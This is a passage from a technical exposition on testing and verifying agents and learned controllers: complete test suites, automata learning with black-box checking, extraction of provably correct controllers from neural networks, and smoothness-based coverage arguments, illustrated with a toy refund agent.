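The second step shows that every transition from those states is right. Suppose that two histories in A · I^(≤k+1) lead the agent to the same state. The agent then responds identically to W after both. Because the agent passed, the reference machine must also respond identically to W after both. W distinguishes all the reference machine's states, so both histories lead the reference machine to the same state. Each state of the agent thus corresponds to exactly one state of the reference machine. The suite has tried every input from every state of the agent, and each time the output was right and the next state corresponded to the right reference state. Since the agent also starts in the state that corresponds to the reference machine's initial state, it follows by induction that its outputs are right on every input sequence.

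The argument doesn't require access to the agent's internals, but it does require the bound from the first step. Without that bound, the tester could not know that k rounds were enough.

### An agent that passes 24 tests

Suppose the refund agent refuses an unverified customer five times, then pays at the sixth *ask* in a row and at every further *ask* until the next *id*. It behaves correctly with verified customers. Its seven states are Verified and six variants of Unverified, one for each number of refusals so far, from zero to five.

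None of the 24 tests for k = 3 contains more than five *ask*s in a row, so the agent passes them all. This is consistent with the theorem, which for k = 3 covers only agents with at most five states. The suite for k = 4 happens to expose the agent because one of its 48 tests consists of six *ask*s, but the theorem guarantees that a suite will expose a faulty seven-state agent only from k = 5, which requires 96 tests.

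The limit of five states is exact in this case, because a simpler faulty agent with six states also passes all 24 tests. This agent treats the customer as verified after five refusals in a row.

Every finite suite has such a limit, and a tester can calculate a number of states at which the guarantee has certainly failed. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves that if the shortest test that is not the beginning of another has length L, the suite is not complete for machines with (L + 1) · n states. For the 24 tests, L is 5 and n is 2, so the suite is not complete for machines with 12 states.

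### Why a small number of extra states is hard to justify

A tester who sees only the agent's answers has little basis for assuming that k is small. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in an implementation can double its number of states. If the refund agent also remembered five yes-or-no facts about the customer, such as whether the customer had been rude, and these affected its answers, it could have 64 states. Allowing for 62 extra states would take 3 · 2⁶² tests, or about 14 billion billion. The suite also grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of inputs.

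Researchers knew about this growth from the beginning. In 1956 Edward Moore described machines like combination locks, in which only one exact input sequence reaches a particular state. In 1964 F. C. Hennie wrote that practical tests for systems with appreciably more states than the specification would require further work.

Vaandrager and Melse respond to Hennie by changing the tester's assumption. Their fault domain contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from A followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. The tester has to assume that any extra states lie close to ordinary, well-understood situations, but not that there are few of them. They also add all machines, of any size, in which two different sequences from A lead to equivalent states, since the usual suites detect these anyway. They call a suite k-A-complete if it is complete for the combined domain. If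 A contains exactly one sequence for each state of the specification, such a suite is also m-complete for m = n + k.

The new domain includes much larger machines. For the refund agent with k = 3, it includes agents with up to 23 states, compared with five under the old bound. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a 55-state, 13-input model of an internet server's connection protocol. With k = 2, the old domain stops at 57 states, while the new one includes machines with up to 9,309.

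Testers get this larger guarantee without running any more tests if they use the W-method or one of its two established refinements, Wp and HSI. Vaandrager and Melse prove that Wp and HSI are k-A-complete, and the W-method is a special case of Wp. The 24 refund tests therefore already covered agents with up to 23 states in which every state is within three messages of the start or of the first check. The agent that gives in to persistence is still outside the domain, because its last state is five messages from the start.

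Three newer methods, H, SPY and SPYH, produce smaller suites by being more selective about which states to tell apart and how, but they do not always give the larger guarantee. The H-method only has to compare two points in its tests if one lies on the way to the other, which is enough for m-completeness but can miss a confusion between states on different branches. One counterexample uses a turnstile that a coin unlocks, for which a published SPYH suite of five tests is complete for machines with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty five-state turnstile in which every state is at most one step from those that A reaches. It passes all five tests, but the sequence coin, push, coin, push reveals the fault. Optimising a suite for one fault domain can therefore remove tests that would have detected faults outside that domain.

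Vaandrager and Melse acknowledge that it is an open question whether real faults usually lie in the new domain for small k. They mention one encouraging experiment, in which Hübner, Huang and Peleska inserted faults into a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods found considerably more of these faults than random testing did, even when the faulty system was outside the domain for which the suite was complete.

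Testers can also reduce the number of tests by assuming more about the system. Kruger and colleagues observe that in many systems most inputs do nothing interesting. In one industrial model of a component of a chip-making machine, about 100 inputs always lead to the same dead end. Such inputs still need testing, but testers can leave most of them out of the middle part of each test, which is meant to discover new states. For a toy coffee machine with four inputs and k = 2, leaving two inputs out of the middle part reduces the suite from 112 tests to 12.

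A tester who cannot see inside the system cannot check whether the assumption is true. Kruger and colleagues therefore use several such suites side by side and favour those that have found faults before. This finds faults faster, but it gives no guarantee if the assumptions are false.

### From infinitely many inputs to a few classes

The W-method tries every input, so it needs a finite list of them. The amount in a refund request, or the speeds and positions a train controller reads, can have too many possible values to list, so the tester has to group the inputs into classes and test representatives, as under a uniformity hypothesis. The theory of symbolic machines derives these classes from assumptions about the conditions on which the system's behaviour depends.

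Suppose the shop's agent should pay verified customers up to 100 dollars and refuse larger requests. If the agent's decision depends only on whether the amount exceeds 100 dollars, then 50 and 150 can represent all amounts, but not if the agent also treats requests for exactly 73 dollars differently.

Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, give the most recent version of this theory. Each transition of a symbolic machine has a guard, which is a condition on the current input, and a formula that computes the output from that input. The fault domain contains the machines that use only guards from a known finite list G and formulas from a known finite list E, and that have at most m distinguishable states. A finite set of inputs is representative if it meets two requirements:

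- Whenever two guards can be true of the same input, the set contains an input for which both are true.
- Whenever two formulas give different outputs somewhere in that overlap, the set contains an input from the overlap for which they differ.

In their example, inputs are integers. There are six guards: x is at most zero, positive, even, odd, strictly between −10 and 10, or outside that range. The output formulas are 0, x, x², 2x and x + 1. Four numbers are enough to represent all the integers: −11, −2, 7 and 14. The number 2 could not replace 14, because it lies between −10 and 10, or 7, because it is even. It also would not distinguish x² from 2x, since both equal 4 when x is 2.

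One of the faulty systems they consider checks whether the number is positive in a state where it should check whether it is even. The input 7 followed by 14 reveals the error. Both systems respond to 7 with 14. The correct system then responds to 14, which is even, with x = 14, while the faulty one responds with x + 1 = 15.

Huang and Peleska prove that if two machines agree on all sequences of representative inputs, they agree on all sequences. The proof takes any input sequence and replaces each input with a representative that satisfies the same two guards, the one the reference machine follows at that step and the one the system follows. It chooses the representative so that the two output formulas differ on it if they differ on any input satisfying both guards. The new sequence takes both machines along the same paths. Since the machines agree on it, the output formulas at each step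 agree on every input that satisfies both guards, so the machines also agree on the original sequence. A tester can therefore apply the W-method, or any other complete method for finite machines, to the representatives alone.

The result applies to deterministic machines that have a reliable reset and whose guards and formulas depend only on the current input. The lists G and E replace the assumption that all inputs in a class behave alike. The lists are easier to justify if someone can read the program.

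### The freight-train controller

Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, describe a case in which a finite test suite can prove a system correct. The system is the controller of an autonomous freight train. It reads whether the power is on, whether there is an obstacle on the track, the train's position and speed, how reliable the position estimate is, how far the train may travel, and where it would stop if it began braking. It then commands the train to accelerate, coast or brake.

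They construct the tests in four steps:

1. They divide the inputs into classes by listing every possible combination of true and false guards. This gives 28 classes. One contains all inputs with the power off, because nothing else then matters. Another contains the situations in which the train is far from its destination and sure of its position, but too fast.
2. They treat each class as a single input symbol, which turns the controller into an ordinary finite-state machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states.
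3. They apply the H-method, allowing for no extra states. It produces about 600 tests.
4. They replace each class in each test with specific numbers. In one test, the train is standing still without permission to move, and the controller should not accelerate. Permission to travel to position 10,000 then arrives, and it should.

Each test has at most four steps: up to two to reach any given state, one to try an input, and one to identify the resulting state.

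The guarantee assumes that the program has no states beyond the model's six and that it uses the same guards as the model. An outside tester could not confirm either assumption. But developers of safety-critical control software must make the source code available for analysis, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, can check both. Code generated directly from the model has no extra states by construction. Eder and colleagues conclude that passing such a suite amounts to a proof that the software is logically correct. They also reject the objection that complete suites are too large for practical use, because suites grow exponentially only when they must allow for unknown extra states, and the analysis has already established the number of states.

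The proof covers one software module, not the whole train. Some of the 600 tests describe physically implausible situations, such as a train that is suddenly near its destination without having approached it, and others end while the train is still accelerating. Eder and colleagues agree that complete suites are unsuitable for testing whole systems, and propose testing those with simulated journeys that obey the laws of motion.

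A neural network offers no comparable list of guards, and whether a trained policy has few states is a separate question.

### When the specification only permits

The W-method tests for equivalence, meaning the agent must give exactly the same answers as the reference machine. The refund rule also lets the agent refuse a verified customer, and requires only that every trace the agent can produce be allowed. Testers call this relation refinement, or reduction.

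The W-method's suite loses its guarantee if the rule's automaton judges the answers. Suppose an agent refuses everyone until the first identity check and afterwards alternates between refusing and paying, starting with a refusal after each new check. It has three states, so the six tests for k = 1 should catch it, but it passes them all. Its answers to *id, ask, ask, ask* are *ok, refuse, pay, refuse*, which the rule allows. At the next *ask*, it pays a second time on a single check, which the rule forbids.

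The proof fails for this agent because *ask* no longer reveals whether the customer is entitled to a payment. The agent reaches the same state after *id*, when it may pay, and after *id, ask, ask*, when it has already paid. In both cases it responds to the next *ask* with *refuse*, which is legal, so the test does not detect that the agent has confused the two situations.

Longer tests restore the guarantee. At each step of a run, the automaton and the agent are each in some state. A shortest violation never repeats a pair of states, because cutting out the steps between the repeats would give a shorter violation. The automaton can be in two states before a violation, so if the agent has at most m states, a shortest violation takes at most 2m steps. Running all sequences of 2m inputs is therefore enough. That is 64 sequences for three-state agents and 16,384 for seven-state agents, compared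 with 6 and 96 when testing for equivalence. More sophisticated methods need fewer tests, but refinement remains harder to test than equivalence.

Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, compare two ways to deal with this. Their requirements have the form "whenever the inputs so far would put the reference machine in state q, the input x must produce an output from the set Z". For instance, a train's speed monitor should apply the normal brakes when the train is too fast. Applying the emergency brakes is acceptable, while releasing the brakes is not. Satisfying such requirements is equivalent to refining a very permissive machine, which allows every output in Z and, where no requirement applies, any output at all. (The form cannot express the whole refund rule, because it tracks only the inputs, and a verified customer keeps the right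 to a payment if the agent's answer was a refusal.)

The approach that needs fewer tests uses a strict oracle, which fails the system for any departure from the reference machine, but includes only the tests needed to guarantee the requirement. Any system that passes satisfies the requirement, but one that fails may satisfy it too. The other, tolerant approach accepts every permitted output, and a system passes its suite if and only if it satisfies the requirement. For a small machine with three states, the strict approach takes 4 tests, the tolerant one takes 16, and testing for full equivalence takes 5. The 4 strict tests are not enough under the tolerant standard, and Huang and Peleska give an example of a faulty system that would pass them.

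They recommend the strict approach for practical use and try it on a model of the controller for an aircraft's "fasten seat belt" and "return to seat" signs. The model has 24 states and nine inputs. The narrow requirement in the table covers only what the signs show when the cabin loses pressure, while the broad one covers all the safety-related outputs and the pilot's manual switch.

| Extra states | Tests for equivalence | Tests for the broad requirement | Tests for the narrow requirement |
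|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 | 337 | 193 |
| 1 | 4,069 | 3,035 | 1,737 |
| 2 | 35,325 | 27,327 | 15,633 |

Focusing on safety-relevant behaviour reduces the number of tests by between a quarter and two thirds, but each extra state still multiplies that number by about nine, the number of inputs.

### When the system's answers vary

If the agent's answers vary between runs, the tester can repeat each test and assume fairness, meaning that every possible answer will appear if the test is repeated often enough. Complete suites exist for such systems, but the fairness assumption does not determine how many repetitions are enough.

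*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) makes no such assumption. It treats the system as an opponent that uses any freedom the specification allows to hide its faults. A fixed sequence of inputs is often useless against such an opponent, so the paper's tests are strategies that choose each input in response to what the system has just done.

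One example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, where a camera must photograph any car that races off the moment the farm road's light turns green. The specification requires the light to turn green eventually for a waiting car, but not at any particular time, so a tester cannot schedule the fast start in advance. Under the strategy, the tester keeps the farm road empty until the highway has a green light, then lets a car wait until the farm road's light turns green and drives it away at once. Every correct controller must then photograph the car, so a controller whose camera signal is permanently off violates the specification, however it times its lights.

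The same idea helps with the refund agent. To look for double payments, the tester should verify a customer, ask for a refund until the agent pays, and then ask again. This works only if the agent eventually pays, which the refund rule does not require.

Bloem and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee than completeness. If the test runs long enough, their strategies reveal every fault of a kind the tester has named, such as a stuck signal, in any system that is otherwise correct. In a case study on safety-critical satellite software, these strategies detected inserted faults that random tests had missed because triggering the faults required complicated input sequences.

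*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, November 2026) extends the W-method beyond deterministic machines to effectful automata, whose transitions can do more than lead to a single next state. For example, a transition may lead to several possible states at once or carry a numerical weight. The key idea is that a state cover no longer has to reach every combination of states separately, because the tester can build some combinations from others.

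One of their examples is an automaton that accepts a sequence of the letters a and b if the third letter from the end is an a. A nondeterministic automaton needs four states for this, and an equivalent deterministic one needs eight. Each time the position moves one letter further from the end, the deterministic automaton and its state cover double in size, while the new method's cover grows by only one sequence. With no additional steps for unknown states, the new method's suite for the four-state automaton has 24 sequences, and its suites grow with the square of the number of states instead of exponentially. As in Vaandrager and Melse's work, the fault domain depends on what the state cover can reach, not on a fixed number of states.

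Even with this theory, a tester still has to repeat tests on an agent that samples its answers. Kocsis and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if at least one possible run accepts it, and they assume that the tester can observe this verdict directly, so the verdict is the same every time even though the automaton is nondeterministic. Their framework also applies in principle to probabilistic automata, but each test would have to return the exact probabilities of the possible outputs. A tester can only estimate these from repeated runs, and Kocsis and colleagues leave the analysis of such estimates to future work.

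## Can a learned agent be reduced to a small machine and then checked?

A complete test suite compares the agent with a reference machine written beforehand, but a designer may have only a rule that permits many behaviours. Automata learning instead builds a machine from the agent's responses, and a model checker then checks that machine against the rule. Because the machine is small, the model checker can cover all of its infinitely many runs. The result also applies to the agent if the machine behaves exactly as the agent does, so the tester needs a reason to believe that it does.

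### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. In L*, a learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input sequence and finds out how the system responds to it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is equivalent to the system or returns an input sequence on which the two differ.

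The learner records the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. For a correct refund agent, the first table looks like this:

| History | Answer to *id* | Answer to *ask* |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | ok | refuse |
| id | ok | pay |
| ask | ok | refuse |
| id, id | ok | pay |
| id, ask | ok | refuse |

The first two rows differ, so those histories must lead to different states. The other three histories extend the first two by one input, and each has the same row as one of them. The learner can therefore assign a destination to every transition, which gives the two-state refund machine. If an extension had matched neither row, the learner would have added a third state. If two histories with equal rows had led to different rows after the same input, it would have added a column to tell the two histories apart.

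The agent that pays at the sixth *ask* in a row produces the same table, although it has seven states. Only the equivalence query can correct the learner. A teacher who knew the agent would return six *ask*s, and the learner would add rows and columns until it had separated all seven states. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) starts from L#, a recent successor to L*. In L#, every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so the learner needs no more equivalence queries than the agent has states.

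### Black-box checking

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real agent whose inner workings are unknown. In 1999, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which uses conformance tests in place of the teacher's answer. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025), a review of learning-based testing, traces the underlying idea to Budd and Angluin in 1982. The idea is that a test set is adequate if the model inferred from it is equivalent to the system.

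Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The learner builds a machine from the system's answers.
2. A model checker compares the machine with the specification.
3. If the machine has a violating run, the tester replays its inputs on the real system. If the system also violates the specification, the search is over. Otherwise the replay has exposed an error in the machine, and the learner corrects it.
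4. If the machine satisfies the specification, the tester runs conformance tests to look for any difference between the machine and the system. A difference sends the learner back to the first step. If there is none, the procedure reports that the system satisfies the specification.

A reported violation is certain because the system itself has produced it, but a reported success is only as reliable as the conformance tests in the last step.

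Black-box checking suits rules that permit several answers, which the W-method handles poorly. The earlier agent, which refuses everyone until the first identity check and then alternates between refusing and paying, passed six tests judged by the rule's automaton because each of its answers was legal. In black-box checking, the conformance tests compare the agent with its own learned machine, so it doesn't matter whether the answers are legal. The learner's first guess is a one-state machine that always refuses. Running all eight sequences of three inputs refutes this guess, since the agent answers *id, ask, ask* with *ok, refuse, pay*. The learner then finds all three states, and the model checker finds the double payment.

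Conformance testing is slow when every test is a simulated drive or flight. Shijubo and colleagues run it less often by also checking the machine against a stricter rule, for example with "p and q" in place of "p or q". An inaccurate machine is more likely to violate the stricter rule, and replaying the violation can expose the inaccuracy without conformance tests. This made the search up to 66% faster on a model of a car's automatic transmission. The extra check does not make a reported success more certain, because that still depends on a final round of conformance tests.

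### The guarantee that survives

Conformance tests are complete only for a fault domain, so they cannot fully replace the equivalence query. Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues (2019), in *CacheQuery*, state exactly what remains. If the learner returns a machine H with |H| states, and the system has passed a suite that is complete for k extra states, then

the system is equivalent to H, or it has more than |H| + k states.

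If H also satisfies the specification, then either the system satisfies it on every input sequence or the system has more than |H| + k states. This assumes that the system is a deterministic finite-state machine and that the tester can reset it.

Suppose a tester allows three extra states when checking the agent that gives in at the sixth *ask*. The tester learns the two-state refund machine, runs the 24 tests that the agent is known to pass, and reports that the agent obeys the rule. The guarantee applies only to agents with at most 2 + 3 = 5 states, and this agent has seven, so the guarantee is true but doesn't help the shop.

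Learning gives the tester a lower bound on the agent's number of states, which they would otherwise have to guess. The agent has responded differently from each of the |H| learned states, so it has at least that many. But its answers give no upper bound, so k remains an assumption. A large learned machine can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. With 160 learned states and k = 1, the guarantee excludes only faulty systems with at most 161 states.

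### A case where it works: cache policies

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory divided into sets, each with a few places called lines. When new data arrives for a full set, a replacement policy decides which line to empty. Manufacturers document these policies poorly. Vila and colleagues learned several of them from Intel processors by measuring how long memory accesses took.

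Vila and colleagues use a program, Polca, to track the cache's contents, so the learner has to learn only the cache's policy. If every block of memory were an input, the learner would have to learn the contents too. With Polca, it needs only n + 1 inputs for a set with n lines: "line i was used", for each line, and "empty a line". To find out which line the processor emptied, Polca repeats the whole access sequence and then loads one of the old blocks, trying each in turn until one is slow to load.

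In the fastest cache of each of the three processors, the learner found a 128-state policy that researchers already believed Intel used. This took more than 50,000 queries. In the two newer processors, it also found undocumented policies of 160 and 175 states. A program synthesiser then reduced the 160-state machine to a few rules. Each line has an age from 0 to 3. A line that is used gets age 0, newly loaded data gets age 1, and the policy empties the first line with age 3. Whenever no line has age 3, all lines except the most recently accessed one grow older. These rules are good additional evidence that the learned machine is correct, though the guarantee does not depend on them. A machine with missing or spurious states would be unlikely to fit such a short description, and the rules closely resemble a published design.

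Even here, Vila and colleagues had to work to satisfy the assumptions. They switched off other processor cores and the hardware that loads data in advance, so they may have learned only part of a policy that reacts to these. For some caches they had to find a reset sequence by hand. They could detect a wrong sequence because the same queries then received different answers and the learning algorithm stopped with an error. The method failed on the oldest processor's largest cache because the cache had 16 lines per set, the processor offered no way to use fewer, and one of the sets behaved nondeterministically.

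Cache policies suit this method because engineers design them as small deterministic circuits, and the learner needed only five to nine inputs for the policies it recovered. In simulation, where answers are fast and free of noise, the same method learned a policy with 32,768 states in 34 hours, but learning time grew roughly exponentially with the number of cache lines for almost every policy. Kruger and colleagues report that learning a complete model of a large real system within a day is often still infeasible, particularly when there are many inputs. Their remedy is to tell the learner in advance which inputs only produce errors. This speeds up learning by a factor of ten to several orders of magnitude, depending on how much the tester knows.

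### Automata from neural networks before 2025

A recurrent neural network reads its inputs one at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state. It therefore resembles a finite-state machine, and researchers have long tried to replace such networks with explicit automata. In the doctoral thesis *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) learned automata from recurrent networks trained on regular languages, the languages that a finite automaton can recognise. A small correct machine therefore exists for each task, though the network may not have learned it. The thesis also discusses what kind of simplification would be needed before doing the same for networks trained on natural language.

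The thesis also applies automata learning to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. In this case, the learned machine describes the agent's environment, including its random events. Testers can use it to compare several trained agents and to direct tests to interesting situations, but checking the machine does not verify any agent's policy.

If the system's answers are random, the learner cannot fill in a cell of its table with one query. Muškardin's algorithm collects repeated answers and uses a statistical test to decide whether two histories lead to the same state. The choice of test can change the learned machine. Suppose a drinks machine answers "coffee" 147 times and "init" 7 times after one history, and "coffee" 65 times and "init" 16 times after another. At the same significance level, one common test treats the two histories as the same state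 and another separates them. Long histories are also hard to observe. If each of eight answers has two equally likely values, the tester needs 256 attempts on average to see one particular sequence. The algorithm stops when the number of ambiguous rows levels off, because in experiments the model's accuracy levelled off at about the same time. This stopping rule is sensible, but it does not give a guarantee of the form |H| + k.

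### Networks that learned to calculate

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to reduce trained agents to small machines. Its agents work on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the agent reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves or stops. The controller, which makes these decisions, has a fixed size, but it can use as many cells as it needs for working, so it can add numbers of any length by the method taught in school.

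Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert controller for each task by hand and recorded its traces. The network learned to predict the expert's next action from what the expert had read, without seeing the expert's internal state. In the main type of network, the hidden state h is a list of numbers, and each symbol x has a matrix A[x]. When the network reads x, it replaces h with A[x]h. Two other matrices turn the old h into scores for the possible symbols and moves, and the network carries out the highest-scoring ones. For binary addition, a hidden state of 11 numbers and 891 trained weights were enough.

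| Task | Training traces | Longest operand in training | Longest operand in tests | Training runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a network had to match every one of the expert's actions on ten random pairs of numbers of the maximum length, and on all pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and one wrong action counts as failure. Papazov and colleagues included the repeated digits because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had multiplied random 2,000-bit numbers without error but failed on long carries and symmetric inputs. All nine networks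 trained on binary addition passed the random pairs, but four of them failed on the pairs with repeated digits.

They also trained a universal controller, which reads the description of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) from the grid and runs that machine. After training on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols, it ran those programs and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols.

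### Small machines that pass every short test

These results are impressive, but the training data did not guarantee them. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers that match the expert on every trace within the training lengths but fail on longer inputs.

The binary addition expert has 11 states. In the first, it moves right across the left-hand number until it reaches the plus sign. The spurious controller has 14 states because it replaces this one with four that count digits, and it stops if it reaches a fourth digit. It takes the same actions as the expert when the left-hand number has up to three digits, so the two agree on all 196 pairs of numbers within the training lengths. Given 1111 + 1, however, it stops at the fourth step without solving the sum. The binary multiplication expert has 32 states, and a spurious version with 38 stops at the sixth digit.

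A regularity hypothesis with a limit of three digits is therefore false for a machine only three states larger than the correct one. Tests of 5,000 digits rule out these controllers, but not a fault that first appears at 6,000 digits. A trained network can have such a fault, for instance if an internal value grows slightly at every step until it changes a decision.

Some evidence suggests that training tends to avoid such rules. In a second type of network, versions with two or three times as many dimensions as the expert has states were large enough to represent the spurious controllers. Yet on each binary task, five of the six training runs with these larger versions passed the longest tests. Papazov and colleagues think this suggests that the training procedure favours rules that do not depend on length. They have not established what causes this tendency or how reliable it is, so a tester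 cannot use it as a bound.

### Why no algorithm can compute a sufficient length

For any two controllers, some finite test length is sufficient. The length of the shortest input on which they differ is enough, and if they never differ, any length will do. But Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the descriptions of two arbitrary controllers.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. For any program N and input w, one can construct two controllers that, given a grid input of length L, both simulate N on w for exactly L steps, using identical actions. They then perform different final actions if N has stopped and finish identically if it has not. The controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when N never stops on w. If an algorithm could compute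 a sufficient test length for them, one could run both controllers on the finitely many inputs up to that length and see whether they ever differ. Since every run terminates, this would decide whether N stops on w, which is impossible.

This is consistent with the existence of complete test suites for finite-state machines, even though each controller on the grid has finitely many states, because those suites let the tester choose every input. In a conformance test, the tester feeds symbols directly to the controller, in any order. As with violations of the refund rule, the tester can then leave out the inputs between two visits to the same pair of states, so for machines with 11 and 14 states, 11 · 14 = 154 inputs are always enough. On the grid, the tester chooses only the starting configuration, and afterwards the controller reads what it has written. Two controllers may return to the same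 pair of states many times while the grid keeps changing. The tester cannot leave out the steps in between, because they produced the symbols that the controllers read next. An agent that stores notes in files and rereads them later has a similar kind of external memory.

A tester could still bypass the grid and feed symbols directly to the controller, but there are two problems. First, the test could reject a controller that works. One of the controllers that Papazov and colleagues extracted for binary addition has 17 states even after equivalent states are merged, so it must respond differently from the 11-state expert to some sequence of symbols. It still adds every pair of binary numbers correctly, because no such sequence occurs during an addition. Second, the tester would need a bound on the network's states. Eleven 32-bit numbers can take about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations of values, and no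 complete suite can allow for that many extra states.

### Extracting a controller and proving it correct

The lemma rules out a general procedure that works for every pair of controllers, but it does not rule out proving that a particular controller is correct if it is small enough to analyse. Papazov and colleagues use two methods to obtain such a controller from a trained network.

The first method groups similar hidden states. A program runs the network on sample inputs, records its hidden state at every step, and links any two hidden states within a distance ε of each other. Each linked group becomes one state of the new machine. If the same symbol leads from one group to several others, the program merges those groups. If a group contains contradictory actions for the same symbol, ε was too large, so the program halves it and starts again. Transitions that never occurred in the sample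 remain undefined.

The second method applies to the second type of network, in which each column of each matrix is a list of probabilities. Further training adds a penalty, 1 − Σpᵢ² for each column, which is zero only when one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. As the penalty's weight increases, the columns come very close to this form. Choosing the largest entry in each column then gives a deterministic machine. This type of network failed to learn the decimal tasks, so the second method produced only three controllers.

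| Task | Expert's states | States found by grouping | States found by sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Universal controller | 15 | 44 | 28 |

Each of the eight extracted controllers has a proof that it acts exactly as the expert does on valid inputs of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "seek the separator" or "propagate a carry", and lists which states of the extracted controller may occur in each phase. A program then checks that, at every permitted step, both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and arrive in matching states. The 22-state addition controller requires 50 such checks.

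The rest of the proof shows by induction that the phases cover every possible addition. The invariant is that after the expert has processed k digits of the right-hand number, the left side of the grid holds the left-hand number plus the value of those k digits. This argument replaces the missing test length because it holds for any number of digits.

The proofs also make a controller's limits explicit. The 44-state universal controller is correct for every nonempty input. No sampled run began on a blank cell, so the controller cannot take the first step on an empty input, and the theorem excludes that case.

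### From the proof back to the network

The proofs are about the extracted controllers. To apply them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues need a further assumption for each method.

For the grouping method, they assume that the extracted machine is stable, meaning that adding more runs of the network to the sample will not change it. The evidence is that the machine eventually stopped changing as the sample grew. For binary addition, it reached its final form after 4 of 100 runs, but for decimal multiplication only after 1,870 of 2,000. As with a regularity hypothesis, the assumption is that no new behaviour will appear beyond the cases already examined.

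The assumption for the sharpening method is more precise. In an ideal network, the hidden state would always have a single 1, marking the current state of the extracted machine, and zeros elsewhere. Let ε be the greatest total deviation from this ideal at any step of any valid run, μ the smallest lead that the correct action ever has over its rivals in the ideal network, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. The network always acts as the extracted machine does if

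μ > ε + 2ρ

The deviation can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can lower the correct score and raise a rival's by ρ each.

The hard part is showing that ε stays small forever. In the sharpened arithmetic networks, the largest entry of every column exceeded 1 − 1.2 · 10⁻⁷. Each step can still add a deviation of up to about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, and in the worst case these deviations would erase a lead of nearly 1 after about four million steps. Adding two 5,000-digit binary numbers made of ones takes 50 million steps. The deviations may well cancel out or fade, but the sharpness of the columns alone does not prove that they do. A developer who deploys the extracted controller instead of the network needs neither assumption, because the proof applies to that controller.

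## Can smoothness let tested points stand for whole regions?

A bound on the number of states suits an agent that reads symbols such as *id* and *ask*. It helps little with a robot's controller, which reads distances and speeds, because the controller's network can respond slightly differently to every value. For such agents, testers more often assume that the output changes gradually with the input. A pass in one state then also covers nearby states, and the tester can calculate how far that coverage extends.

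### The covering argument

The argument needs a number for how comfortably the agent passes a test. This margin, m(x), is positive if the agent obeys the rule in state x, and zero or negative if it breaks the rule. If a robot must steer by less than 30 degrees, for example, the margin can be 30 minus the steering angle. The margin has Lipschitz constant L if, for all states x and y,

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y)

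Suppose that every state lies within a distance ρ of some tested state, and that the margin in every tested state exceeds Lρ. Take any state x and the tested state t nearest to it. Moving from t to x lowers the margin by at most Lρ, so

m(x) ≥ m(t) − Lρ > 0

The agent therefore obeys the rule in x, and since x could be any state, it obeys the rule everywhere. If L is correct, the neighbourhood of each tested state satisfies the uniformity hypothesis. This argument requires the agent to pass each test by a margin, so a bare pass is not enough.

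For an agent that picks from a list of actions, the chosen action can't serve as the margin. It jumps from *refuse* to *pay* at some point, however small the change in the input. But such agents usually compute a score for each action and pick the highest, and the scores can change gradually. The margin is then

m(x) = (highest score of an allowed action) − (highest score of a forbidden action)

If each score has Lipschitz constant K, the gap between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2K, because one score can fall at rate K while the other rises at rate K.

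Suppose strangers ask the refund agent for amounts between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and the gap between *refuse* and *pay* changes by at most 0.02 per dollar. Tests at 10, 30, 50, and so on up to 990 dollars put every amount within 10 dollars of a test, so Lρ is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. If the gap exceeds 0.2 in all 50 tests, the agent refuses every amount. For example, it can't pay a request for 73 dollars, because the gap would have to fall from above 0.2 at 70 dollars to zero at 73 dollars, which is more than three times the assumed maximum rate.

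Sharp thresholds are a problem for the same reason. Under the earlier rule that verified customers get up to 100 dollars, the agent's score gap has to change sign at 100 dollars, so any smooth agent has only a small margin near that point. The shop therefore has to leave a band of amounts in which either answer is acceptable. The amount has to change by at least 20 dollars for the agent to go from a lead of 0.2 for *pay* to a lead of 0.2 for *refuse*.

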